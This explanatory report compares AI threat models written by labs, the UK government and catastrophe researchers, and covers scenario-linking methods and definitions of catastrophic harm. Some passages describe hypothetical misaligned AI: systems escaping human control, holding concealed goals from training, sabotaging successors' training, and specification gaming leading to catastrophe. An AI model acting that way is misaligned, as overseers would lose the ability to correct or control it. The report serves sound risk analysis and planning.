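# Keeping AI threat models consistent across company, national and global levels

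## Threat models of AI companies, governments and global risk researchers

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about, including who or what causes it, by which steps, and with what result. Three groups write threat models for artificial intelligence (AI). Labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, write them to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Governments write them to prepare a country for emergencies. Researchers who study global catastrophe write them to decide which technical and political problems to work on first. The scope widens from one company to one country to the world, and each group defines harm differently, considers different actors and looks a different distance ahead.

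A serious danger from AI would probably cross all three levels. It could begin with one company's model, disrupt a country and spread from there. Anyone who has to act on it will want to know whether the threat models at different levels agree, which is hard to check while companies, governments and researchers use the same words for different things.

### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers call a source of potential harm a hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives high voltage and pathogens as examples. Harm is the damage that results if an event triggers the hazard. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) applies this sequence to weapons: the hazard is a model with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) capabilities, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the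 consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the capability as a hazard rather than a harm because the same biological knowledge also serves medical research, and somebody has to misuse it before it causes harm.

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that lead from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation assigns a likelihood and a severity to those steps, in numbers where the data allow it and in ratings or descriptions otherwise. Touzet and colleagues argue that estimates without scenarios give an incomplete picture of risk, and that people need estimates to weigh one risk against another.

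A short case from Ziosi and colleagues shows the difference. Moderately resourced criminal groups attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI helps them harvest email addresses, generate the malicious code and write convincing messages. Each step now takes less skill and less time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often, and the firms lose more money. That much is scenario building. To estimate the risk, an analyst would need at least three quantities:

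expected yearly loss = attempts per year × share that succeed × loss per success

In an invented example, 1,000 attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and a loss of £50,000 per success, give an expected loss of £1 million a year. If AI raises the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, the expected loss rises to £2.25 million, because the two increases of half multiply.

A test of the model's hacking skill would help estimate one or two of those quantities, but not how many criminals are active or how well small firms defend themselves. Touzet and colleagues make this point about most of the risk estimates that labs publish, which largely measure what models can do. Capabilities are sources of risk, so a capability score is an input to a risk model and leaves out most of the steps between capability and harm.

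In policy planning, "scenario" is also used more loosely to mean one of several plausible descriptions of how events could unfold. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* presents scenarios as a way to find a course of action that works under a range of future conditions, and adds that "they are not predictions". A planning scenario may describe a whole world, including its economy, its alliances, and both good and bad developments, while a threat model traces one harm through such a world.

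### Two meanings of "threat modelling"

The term "threat modelling" came to AI from cybersecurity, where engineers take the attacker's point of view, list the assets worth protecting and look for ways in, to find out what threatens a system. Ziosi and colleagues point out that people who manage the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, sometimes use the same term for a very different exercise, studying what a system threatens in society at large.

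The theft of a model can threaten both the lab and society. A security engineer considers the attack complete once an intruder has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and sees the lab as the victim. Someone who studies threats to society is more concerned with what follows, since the harm depends on what the thief does with the copy. Labs have to consider both. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety policy of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, includes recommendations for the whole industry that cover catastrophic harm through both ordinary use of a product and stolen weights.

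A second disagreement is about whether a threat requires an adversary. Touzet and colleagues reserve "threat modelling" for the branch of risk modelling in which an adversary, such as a criminal or a terrorist group, intends harm. Chin likewise prefers "risk modelling" as the general term because some dangers from AI have no clear threat actor behind them. Anthropic uses the term more broadly, describing threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". It therefore titles a chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) as a threat model even though the chapter is about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The broad sense is better suited to a comparison across levels because the narrow one would exclude accidents and misaligned systems, which many catastrophe researchers worry about most.

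### Labs: safety frameworks

A lab usually sets out its threat models in or alongside a safety framework, a published policy that lists the model capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic's policy dates from September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recounts that the first version defined levels of capability and tied a set of mitigations to each. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a lab's view of what is dangerous can influence regulation.

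These policies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are stated levels of model ability at which the company calls for stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers systems that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For models past that threshold, the company plans classifiers that guard against dangerous uses, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter security. Its other thresholds cover novel weapons, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of large research teams.

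AI companies use threat models to decide whether to train or release a model, and with which protections. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports, in which it explains how capabilities, threat models and safeguards fit together and whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks.

A threshold of this kind is a proxy for risk, not a measurement of it. US aviation regulators cap the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour, but an AI capability threshold usually contains no comparable figure. Ziosi and colleagues object that it captures the possibility of harm while often neglecting the context around the model, such as who is trying to attack whom, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate. The practice is understandable, because a lab can test its own model before release but has no comparable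 way to assess the world's criminals.

### Governments: national risk registers

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks to the country, each scored for likelihood and impact. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* is the public version of the internal National Security Risk Assessment and is written for people who plan for emergencies in public bodies, businesses and voluntary organisations.

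*A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains how the UK government scores risks. For each risk, officials set aside highly unlikely extremes and assess the worst plausible version, called the "reasonable worst-case scenario". Likelihood runs from 1 (below 0.2%) to 5 (above 25%). It covers the next five years for accidents and natural hazards, but only the next two for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. Impact also runs from 1 to 5 and is based on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions, including human welfare, essential services, the economy and the environment. The 2026 edition has 95 entries, of which 87 are standalone risks and 8 are linked scenarios. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen, assumed to cause symptoms in up to half the population, gets the top impact score and a likelihood of 5–25%.

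Touzet and colleagues cite the register as an example of semi-quantitative estimation, in which assessors put numbers on qualitative judgements. These estimates are precise enough for the register's use. The Cabinet Office (2025), the department at the centre of the UK government, makes continuous assessment the first objective of its resilience plan, "to target interventions and resources". Ministers need to know whether to spend more on flood defences or on vaccine stockpiles. They also prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs the same backup generator whether a storm or an AI-assisted cyber attack brought down the grid.

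The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term pressure like climate change. It assesses chronic risks by a different method from the acute risks in the register, which are sudden events with a beginning and an end. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks. Officials responsible for each acute risk must show how the chronic ones feed into it, so AI enters the register mostly as something that worsens other risks. For instance, the guide notes that AI can automate cyber attacks and make them easier to launch.

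A single country can have several official accounts of AI danger, even before company and global threat models are considered. In February 2026 a UK member of parliament asked whether the next national risk register would include scenarios in which an AI system escapes human control. Jarvis (2026), the Cabinet Office minister who replied in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave no commitment and pointed to the AI risk register of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which does include them. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) adds five futures against which departments can test their policies. In the fifth, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), AI systems have picked up concealed goals during training and hold significant control over critical systems. The government's chief scientific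 adviser, Angela McLean, hopes that departments will use the five scenarios as a "shared baseline".

### Researchers: global catastrophe scenarios

At the global level, most threat models are stories about how advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Many first appeared on online forums for AI safety research, such as LessWrong. LessWrong's index page *Threat Models (AI)* describes a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out, and credits a stricter definition to Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind.

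In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Shah defines a threat model as a combination of a development model and a risk model. The development model describes how people come to build a very powerful AI system, and the risk model describes how that system causes an existential catastrophe. Shah calls the system AGI and deliberately leaves its level of power vague.

The development model and the risk model serve different purposes. One well-known story describes a machine that maximises a single goal and therefore seeks power, resources and its own survival. This risk model suggests remedies, such as building systems that pursue goals only mildly, but without a development model it gives no way to judge how likely real systems are to behave that way. When Shah wrote, stories in which AGI grows out of language models had a believable development model but no account of what would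 then go wrong. Shah proposes a threat model with both parts, in which neural networks trained on many tasks develop general skills. Something in the world then changes, for example because of a pandemic, and the system adapts and continues to have a large effect but no longer does what people want.

Shah adds that both halves of a threat model must use the same notion of AGI, a condition that also matters when combining threat models. If the development story ends with a capable office assistant and the catastrophe story begins with a machine that can outwit every government, the two stories cannot be combined, even if each is persuasive alone.

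Sources define "risk model" and "threat model" differently. Shah treats a risk model as one half of a threat model, while Touzet and colleagues treat threat modelling as one branch of risk modelling. A lab employee and a catastrophe researcher could therefore agree that a document "contains a risk model" when one expects likelihoods and the other only a scenario.

In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (November 2022), a group of DeepMind safety researchers gave a complete example of a threat model. They supposed that a misaligned AI had already caused an existential catastrophe and asked which path was most likely to have led there. Their development model was scaled-up deep learning, with human feedback as part of the training and few further fundamental innovations. Their risk model combined specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the letter of its objective but defeats the purpose, with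 goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. Because they assumed the catastrophe, they ranked the paths to it without estimating how probable it was. By the standard of Touzet and colleagues, they built the scenario but did only part of the estimation.

In *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of other researchers' threat models, Kenton, Shah and colleagues (2022) judged each model by how well it would help them generate and choose between alignment research projects. They warned readers not to treat these judgements as overall reviews. Global scenarios also reach diplomats and ministers through documents such as the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments. In its summary of that report, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes loss of control as a hypothesised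 case in which one or more AI systems operate beyond anyone's control.

### Three sound documents, one unclear picture

Suppose an official wants to know how worried to be about misaligned AI and collects a document from each level. Anthropic's policy describes AI systems, widely used inside AI companies, that could sabotage the training of their successors, resulting in "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". The UK register describes AI as a chronic pressure that makes other emergencies worse, while loss of control is on another department's list. The DeepMind researchers suppose that humanity has ended and describe a path to that outcome.

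These threats could be stages of one danger, in which sabotage inside a lab comes first, national disruption might follow, and global catastrophe comes last. They could also be separate dangers that share a name. A lab can suffer sabotage that never affects a power station, and a country can come to depend on badly behaved software without any risk to human survival.

The accounts could instead describe mutually exclusive futures. In the mildest of the five British scenarios, legal, social and safety constraints still limit the autonomy of AI systems in 2030, while one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could replace the company's entire research staff. Planners can reasonably prepare for both. But an analyst who combined the likelihood of an accident in the first future with the size of the damage in the second would produce a risk estimate that applies to neither.

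Biological weapons are a more familiar example of the same difficulty. A lab tests whether its model gives significant help to a person with a science degree. The UK government, in the guide to its register, places chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks at three different points on the matrix and gives no separate figure for AI's contribution. If the lab announces that a new model has crossed the threshold, an official cannot tell from the two documents whether any of the national scores should rise, or whether the people who set them had already allowed for such models.

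## What it means for scenarios at different levels to fit together

Checking whether a lab's capability threshold agrees with a government's risk score requires first defining agreement. Researchers who write scenarios of climate and ecosystem change have worked on this problem since the early 2000s. A global emissions scenario is of little use to a town deciding where to build houses until someone works out its local implications, and different teams have done this in different ways. Their methods also apply outside environmental research. *Large-scale scenarios as ‘boundary conditions’* (Kemp-Benedict, Carlsen and Kartha, 2019) gives a corporation inside the world economy as another possible use.

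Statements at different levels are consistent if they do not contradict one another once their definitions and units have been converted to match. This is a modest requirement, and it is easy to expect too much from it.

### Consistency, accuracy, probability and format

Consistent statements can all be false. Suppose a lab expects no criminals to misuse its new model next year, and the government expects no AI-assisted attacks on hospitals. These expectations are consistent, but both would be false if criminals used the model to attack a hospital that year.

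A contradiction between two forecasts is more informative than one between two scenarios, because at least one of the forecasts must be false, while both scenarios can still be plausible.

People's scenarios can also be consistent even if they disagree about how likely the events are. Two analysts might describe the theft of a model's weights in identical steps, while one puts the chance at 1% a year and the other at 20%. Conversely, people can agree on a probability while their scenarios contradict each other. Two agencies could both put the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack on the power grid at 10%, although one assumes that only governments can obtain the necessary models and the other assumes that anyone can download them.

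Some pairs of probabilities contradict each other. If the blackout in a government's scenario can happen only after thieves have stolen a particular lab's model, the blackout cannot be more likely than the theft. A government that puts the blackout at 10% and a lab that puts the theft at 2% over the same period cannot both be right.

Standardisation, the use of the same units, categories and templates, is a separate matter. An insurer might report an expected loss of £1,000 per firm per year, and a ministry £10 million a year across 10,000 firms. These are the same estimate in different formats. Two ministries could also use the same five-point scale to rate the impact of the same cyber attack, and one could give it a 2 and the other a 5. A shared template makes such a disagreement easier to notice but does not resolve it.

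### Five degrees of linkage

Two scenarios can avoid contradicting each other simply because they have little to do with each other, so it also matters how closely their writers have linked them. The usual terms come from *Linking scenarios across geographical scales in international environmental assessments* (Zurek and Henrichs, 2007), which distinguishes five levels of interconnectedness: equivalent, consistent, coherent, comparable and complementary. *Assessing Consistency of Scenarios Across Scales* (Kurniawan, 2020) explains these levels by how much of their logic, drivers and assumptions the scenarios share. The logic is the central idea of the story, such as a world splitting into rival blocs. Drivers are the variables that shape the whole scenario, such as population or how fast AI capabilities grow, and assumptions specify how each driver develops.

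The examples in this table are invented. They start from a global scenario in which AI advances quickly and countries form rival blocs.

| Degree of linkage | What the two levels share | Example of a national scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent | Logic, drivers and assumptions | A formula derives the country's figures from the global ones |
| Consistent | Logic and drivers, with some freedom over assumptions | The country sets its own rate of AI adoption within the global limits |
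| Coherent | Logic | The country keeps the rival blocs but adds its own drivers, such as the age of its hospitals' computers |
| Comparable | The general issue | The national scenario is also about AI and security but has a different logic |
| Complementary | Little or nothing | The national scenario is about AI in schools, and planners read the two side by side |

Zurek and Henrichs call scenarios at different levels "consistent" when "the higher scale scenarios provide strict boundary conditions for lower scale scenarios". A boundary condition is an assumption that planners take from a higher-level scenario and hold fixed in a lower-level one.

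Their choice of name has caused confusion. If only the two tightest levels count as consistent, readers can easily conclude that coherent, comparable and complementary scenarios are inconsistent. Kurniawan objects that the scheme has no threshold at which scenarios become inconsistent, and would call scenarios inconsistent only if their logic is faulty. By Kurniawan's account, *Linking Futures across Scales* (Biggs, Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues, 2007) is stricter and counts loosely linked scenarios as inconsistent. Researchers also apply the labels differently. For Kurniawan, coherent scenarios need only share a logic, whereas *Harmonizing the Development of Local Socioeconomic Scenarios* (2023), a study of five regions in northern Europe, uses the word for scenarios that also share underlying assumptions.

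Kurniawan's usage is the more practical one for AI because it separates how closely two accounts are linked from whether they conflict. The DeepMind researchers' path to human extinction and the UK register's entry on pandemics have different logics and few drivers in common, which is fine. It would be a problem if a planner relied on both at once and a step in one were impossible in the other.

### Boundary conditions and boundary objects

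A planner can fix the assumptions of a global scenario and work out what follows for one country. The global assumptions then serve as boundary conditions, much as an engineer can fix the temperature at each end of a metal bar to calculate how heat spreads in between. This works only if the country has no real effect on the global assumptions, just as the engineer's method requires that the bar not affect the temperature at its ends.

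Kemp-Benedict and colleagues express that limit both in words and mathematically: planners may hold a global scenario fixed if events at the lower level are too weak to move the world into a different scenario. Jamaica belongs to the Caribbean Community, which has little influence on the world economy, so Jamaican planners can take a global economic scenario as given. Denmark also has little influence by itself, but it belongs to the European Union, which has a great deal, so they call the same procedure "at least questionable" for Denmark.

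Leading AI labs are probably a harder case than Denmark. A hospital can treat the pace of AI progress as given, but a leading lab helps set that pace when it decides what to train and release. Suppose the lab writes a threat model that assumes a fixed pace of progress, concludes that the risk is low and releases a powerful model early. Its competitors may respond by speeding up, and the pace would then no longer be the one the lab assumed.

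A global scenario can also serve as a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that several groups share but each interprets in its own way. The groups then start from the same scenario, but none of them has to hold a particular assumption fixed.

Climate researchers use both approaches, often with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five global narratives of social and economic development with numbers attached. The northern European study used the SSPs as boundary conditions for places with different concerns, including floods in the Norwegian city of Larvik and drought in the rural Netherlands. Its researchers still added local drivers and adapted the global developments where local circumstances required it. *Archetyping shared socioeconomic pathways across scales* (Pedde, Kok and colleagues, 2019) describes a looser procedure, closer to using the SSPs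 as boundary objects, in which participants developing scenarios for Europe and central Asia could choose their own drivers first and then match the result to a global or European SSP.

If global population is a boundary condition, a national scenario that implies a different global population contains an error, whereas if the global scenario is a boundary object, the difference may be a legitimate interpretation. The UK government's chief scientific adviser hopes that departments will use the five official AI scenarios as a shared baseline, which could mean treating them as either boundary conditions or boundary objects. If one department keeps the fifth scenario's AI systems with concealed goals and another drops them as far-fetched, both have still started from the baseline. Their discussions may be better for it, but adding their results together would be a mistake.

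### Two tests for nesting

Nesting means building a lower-level scenario within the assumptions of a higher-level one, so that planners can use the results at the higher level. They need to test the fit in both directions, from the higher level down and from the lower level up.

The downward test is whether the lower-level scenario respects every assumption that the higher-level one holds fixed. If the world has 10 million advanced AI chips in 2030, no country can have 12 million. The upward test is whether the results of all the lower-level scenarios, added together, stay within the higher-level total. Where the total is a target and not just a ceiling, the condition is:

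|sum of lower-level results − higher-level total| ≤ agreed tolerance

Suppose each of five countries writes a scenario in which it owns 3 million of those 10 million chips. Each scenario passes the downward test, but together the five countries would own 15 million chips, so the set fails the upward test. No national team could have found the problem by checking only its own scenario.

Scenarios can fit together even when their figures differ considerably. *Scale issues in scenario development* (Döll, Petschel-Held and Leemans, 2002) describes how the UN's climate panel made emission scenarios from six global models easier to compare. In the "fully harmonized" scenarios, the models' figures for population, economic output and energy use in four world regions agreed to within 10–25%.

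When an upward test fails, some figure has to change, but the test doesn't show which one. Modellers often adjust the lower level. Döll and colleagues describe a global water model in which researchers scaled national population projections until the change in each region matched the global scenario. In a simplified example, the projections for three countries are 50, 30 and 20 million, while the regional scenario gives 110 million. The modeller multiplies each projection by 1.1 and gets 55, 33 and 22 million. The totals now match, but only the national projections changed, even though the regional figure may have been the wrong one.

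Scaling works for population because the number of people in a country is the sum of the numbers in its towns and villages. Döll and colleagues warn that many environmental and social variables do not add up this way. The carbon balance of vegetation has the same unit at every scale, but for a leaf studied over a few minutes it measures photosynthesis, while over decades it also has to include losses from fire and harvest.

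Economic growth rates are a simpler example. Take a region with one economy of £900 billion and another of £100 billion. If the large one grows by 2% and the small one by 12%, they gain £18 billion and £12 billion, so the region grows by 3%. Adding the two rates (14%) or taking their simple average (7%) gives the wrong answer.

Many quantities in AI threat models cannot simply be added together. Two emergencies that each score 3 for impact on a national risk register are not equivalent to one that scores 6, so analysts must convert the scores into deaths or pounds before adding them. Combining the chances of an accident at several labs also takes more than addition.

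### Cross-impact balance analysis

Many parts of a scenario, such as whether governments cooperate or whether the public trusts AI, have no natural unit of measurement. Scenario researchers can use cross-impact balance analysis (CIB) to check whether such developments can occur together. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle developed the method in 2001, described it in detail in 2006 and later set out its mathematics. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) explains that experts choose a set of variables, give each one a few possible states, and judge how far each state of one variable promotes or hinders each state of another, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. Weimer-Jehle recommends that a state's effects on the alternatives within another variable sum to zero, because anything that promotes one alternative holds back the others.

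A scenario contains one state for each variable. Write zᵢ for the state of variable i in the scenario, and Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for the effect of that state on state l of variable j. The impact score of state l is the sum of the effects on it from all the other variables:

θⱼ(l) = Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l), for i ≠ j

The scenario is consistent if no alternative has a higher score than the state it contains:

θⱼ(zⱼ) ≥ θⱼ(l), for every variable j and every state l

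Put another way, the rest of the scenario has to favour each chosen state at least as strongly as any alternative. Ties are allowed.

Kemp-Benedict and colleagues invented a small global model that shows how this works. The trade regime is free, nationalist or mixed, the security stance is relaxed, moderate or alert, and the economy is declining, stagnant, growing moderately or growing rapidly. That gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations. The most cheerful of them has free trade, relaxed security and rapid growth. To check its trade regime, add the effects of the other two states:

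| Effect on the trade regime of | Free | Nationalist | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed security | +1 | −3 | +2 |
| Rapid growth | +3 | −6 | +3 |
| Impact score | +4 | −9 | +5 |

The combination is inconsistent because free trade scores only 4, while mixed trade scores 5. Relaxed security also fails, because free trade and rapid growth together give it a score of 1 − 1 = 0 and give moderate security 2 + 1 = 3. Rapid growth passes because it ties with moderate growth at 4.

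A less ambitious combination, with mixed trade, relaxed security and moderate growth, passes on all three variables:

| Variable | Chosen state and its score | Best alternative and its score |
|---|---|---|
| Trade regime | Mixed: 2 + 2 = 4 | Free: 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Security stance | Relaxed: 2 + 1 = 3 | Moderate: 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Economy | Moderate growth: 4 + 1 = 5 | Stagnant or rapid growth: −1 |

Only four of the 36 combinations are consistent. One has free trade, moderate security and moderate growth. Two others have nationalist trade and a stagnant economy, one with moderate security and the other with alert security.

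The margins in the table also help decide whether the global scenario can serve as a boundary condition. Mixed trade leads free trade by one point. If developments inside countries persistently added two points to free trade, free trade would lead by 5 to 4 and the global scenario would no longer be consistent. A planner who still held the scenario fixed would be ignoring the lower level's effect on it.

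Kemp-Benedict and colleagues applied this reasoning to an invented country and its neighbouring region. They merged global scenarios that small disturbances could turn into each other, reducing the four to two, and then treated those two as fixed. This shortcut produced 15 consistent scenarios for the whole system, compared with 18 from the full calculation after equivalent scenarios were merged. The scenarios it missed were minor. However, the shortcut changed how readily the model settled into each scenario, so it is a better guide to which scenarios are consistent than to which are likely.

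The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of variables. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (Ross and Ross, 2026) studies Germany's energy transition with 15 variables of three states each, which gives more than 14 million combinations. Adding separate variables for several countries can make a full search impractical. *Systematically linking qualitative elements of scenarios across levels, scales, and sectors* (Schweizer and Kurniawan, 2016) proposes "linked CIB" to address this problem. Because many variables have no direct effect on one another, analysts can split one large table of judgements into smaller ones, solve each and link the solutions. They could put global variables in one table and national variables in another, then use the effects between the two tables to determine which solutions fit together.

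Kurniawan later used CIB to study Canada's energy future alongside the world's. Two earlier Canadian studies had assumed that Canada and the world would either both give up fossil fuels or both continue to depend on them. Kurniawan found 88 consistent scenarios, based on expert judgements about both levels. In some, Canada decarbonises while the world does not, and in others the reverse happens. Outcomes at two levels can therefore differ without contradiction. Similarly, a country could suffer badly from AI-assisted crime in a world that manages AI well, if the country's police and companies are unprepared.

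The method tests scenarios against the experts' judgements but does not test whether those judgements are right. Ross and Ross add that a scenario can pass the test and still not make a coherent story. One reason is that CIB adds up effects between pairs of variables. A biological attack might require a capable model, a motivated group and laboratory access all at once, and adding up pairs can miss this combined effect unless the analysts give it its own variable.

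### When a tight link is worth the cost

How closely scenarios should be linked seems to depend on their purpose, so equivalent scenarios are not always the right aim. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of how ecosystem change affects human well-being, produced scenarios at global, regional and local levels. Drawing largely on that work, Biggs and colleagues conclude that tightly coupled scenarios work best for studying how levels interact or for assessing trade-offs between them. However, these scenarios take a lot of time and money and often lose credibility at one or more levels. Loosely linked scenarios seem better for open-ended discussion with the people whose future is at stake. These conclusions come from experience, mostly within one large project, and no controlled comparison supports them, but they fit what later researchers report.

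Local scenarios can lose credibility when the global level leaves too little room for local knowledge. *Harmonizing the Development of Local Socioeconomic Scenarios* notes that local scenarios that experts derive entirely from global ones are easy to compare between regions but may not be relevant to local people. Residents and officials are more likely to use scenarios they write themselves, but the results are harder to compare with others. Pedde and colleagues describe how numbers can make the problem worse, because researchers who keep a local scenario in line with global figures tend to reduce the global narrative to trends in single variables. For example, an account of why people stopped trusting their institutions may be reduced to a trend in economic growth.

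The way people work together also affects how closely their scenarios can fit. Zurek and Henrichs distinguish joint, parallel, iterative, consecutive and independent processes. They argue that the right choice depends on the issue and on whether the scenarios are meant for education, scientific exploration or decision support.

How tightly AI scenarios need to be linked also depends on their purpose. A government needs tightly linked scenarios to work out whether restricting a model in one country would push attackers towards models from another, because the answer depends on movement between levels. A workshop that helps hospital managers imagine a week without their computers can use loosely linked ones. The managers do not need to know the global number of AI chips, and discussing it might convince them that the exercise is irrelevant to their hospital.

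### Two hard cases

Planners sometimes have good reason to use scenarios that conflict. For example, a city's drainage department might plan for 200,000 residents in 2050 while its schools department plans for 150,000. Drains that are too small flood houses and are expensive to replace, while a school can add temporary classrooms. The drainage department can therefore sensibly plan for the high figure and the schools department for the low one, and forcing both to plan for 175,000 could make both decisions worse.

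The conflict becomes harmful when somebody combines the two plans, for instance by dividing the cost of the larger drains among the smaller number of residents. A similar problem can arise with a national risk register, which deliberately describes a reasonable worst case, if a lab estimates the cost of its safeguards by planning for a more typical attack. The two documents may conflict, but both may still be useful as long as nobody mixes their figures.

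Scenarios at different levels can agree perfectly because they share a mistake, which can be worse than an open conflict. In the water model that Döll and colleagues describe, researchers assumed that every country's economy would grow at the same rate as its region, so the national figures automatically added up to the regional totals. In the earlier example, two economies of £900 billion and £100 billion give regional growth of 3% if both grow by 3%, but also if they grow by 2% and 12%. Both futures pass the upward test, but they are very different for someone planning the smaller country's water supply, because a fast-growing economy may need far more water. Döll and colleagues call the assumption "particularly problematic" where countries in the same region differ greatly in economic output.

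CIB has the same weakness if everyone involved starts from the same belief. Ross and Ross replaced the usual human experts with a single language model that simulated five specialists, who were told to challenge one another. Their disagreements may bring out considerations that one specialist would miss, but an error in what the model has learned could affect all five. Ross and Ross mention a panel of different AI models as an alternative, although models trained on similar data might still share some mistakes.

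Threat models at different levels can agree and still be wrong if they rely on the same evidence. Suppose an AI company, a government and a group of catastrophe researchers all rely on one laboratory test, which suggests that current models give little help with biological weapons. The company sees no need for stronger safeguards, the government leaves its risk score unchanged, and the researchers turn to other dangers. If the test misses an important skill, all three are wrong for the same reason, and comparing their documents will not reveal the error. An analyst would have to trace each conclusion back to its evidence and look for a test that none of the three had used.

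## How much harm counts as catastrophic

Companies, governments and researchers set very different minimums for the harm they call "catastrophic". Under a California law, a risk can be catastrophic if it threatens more than 50 people, while a widely used research definition excludes a disaster that kills 10,000. An analyst has to put these definitions on a common scale before checking whether two threat models agree.

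### Definitions with figures

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US law to set safety and transparency requirements for catastrophic risks from the most capable AI models. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the law covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators changed the casualty figure while drafting the bill, and an earlier California State Assembly analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The choice of 50 is a political judgement about where legal duties should begin, since no technical fact about chemical weapons or computer networks singles out that number.

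OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, uses two definitions. One is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. California also counts serious injuries, so an attack that killed 20 people and maimed 200 would meet the law's casualty threshold but not the framework's.

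OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own safety policy, sets a much higher threshold. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if those phrases mean only 2,000 people and $200 billion, the threshold is 40 times the legal one in lives and 200 times in money. OpenAI says it chose a high threshold so that the most severe risks get the attention they deserve, and that other safety measures deal with smaller harms. When OpenAI (2026) published the compliance document in May, it described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

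The two documents differ far less in the capabilities they treat as dangerous. Both set an important biological threshold at the point where a model gives people with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021. Their highest cyber thresholds are also worded almost identically. OpenAI therefore adopted a much lower threshold for harm while keeping the same capability thresholds. That may be reasonable if the same help could lead to either a small attack or a large one. But a chemical release that kills 60 people probably takes less skill than one that kills 5,000, so a model could stay below the capability threshold and still contribute to the smaller attack.

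OpenAI's definition of catastrophic harm may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when its *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

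### Definitions in words

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning", for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic gives no general figure, but one threshold covers new chemical or biological weapons that could have consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, which killed about 7 million people by official counts. The threshold for existing weapons refers only to "catastrophic damages", so it is unclear whether the same benchmark applies.

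The policy also states that Anthropic handles statutory definitions, such as California's, in separate compliance documents. The main one is its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic describes as its means of complying with SB 53 and other rules, while the Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The framework and the policy differ in both the dangers and the amounts of harm they cover. The framework includes cyber attacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which has its own threshold in the policy. An employee assessing a chemical attack that might kill 60 people would have to treat it as catastrophic for legal purposes, but could reasonably leave it out of an assessment under the policy.

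In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) recommends that governments adopt a definition in line with California's, which sets a lower bar than the company's own policy. The difference is understandable because the proposal is mostly about testing and disclosure, which make sense for smaller disasters too.

Vague definitions are common in the industry. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind and Meta, against 65 criteria. One group of criteria covered whether a company had defined its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, in terms of probability and severity. Every company scored below 25% on this group. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Several companies have revised their frameworks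 since, so the scores reflect practice in 2025.

National governments use both scores and words to describe harm. The UK's National Risk Register scores impact from 1 to 5 but sets no single threshold above which an event counts as serious. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 gives no number of deaths in its definition of global catastrophic risk, which is the risk of events that could significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale.

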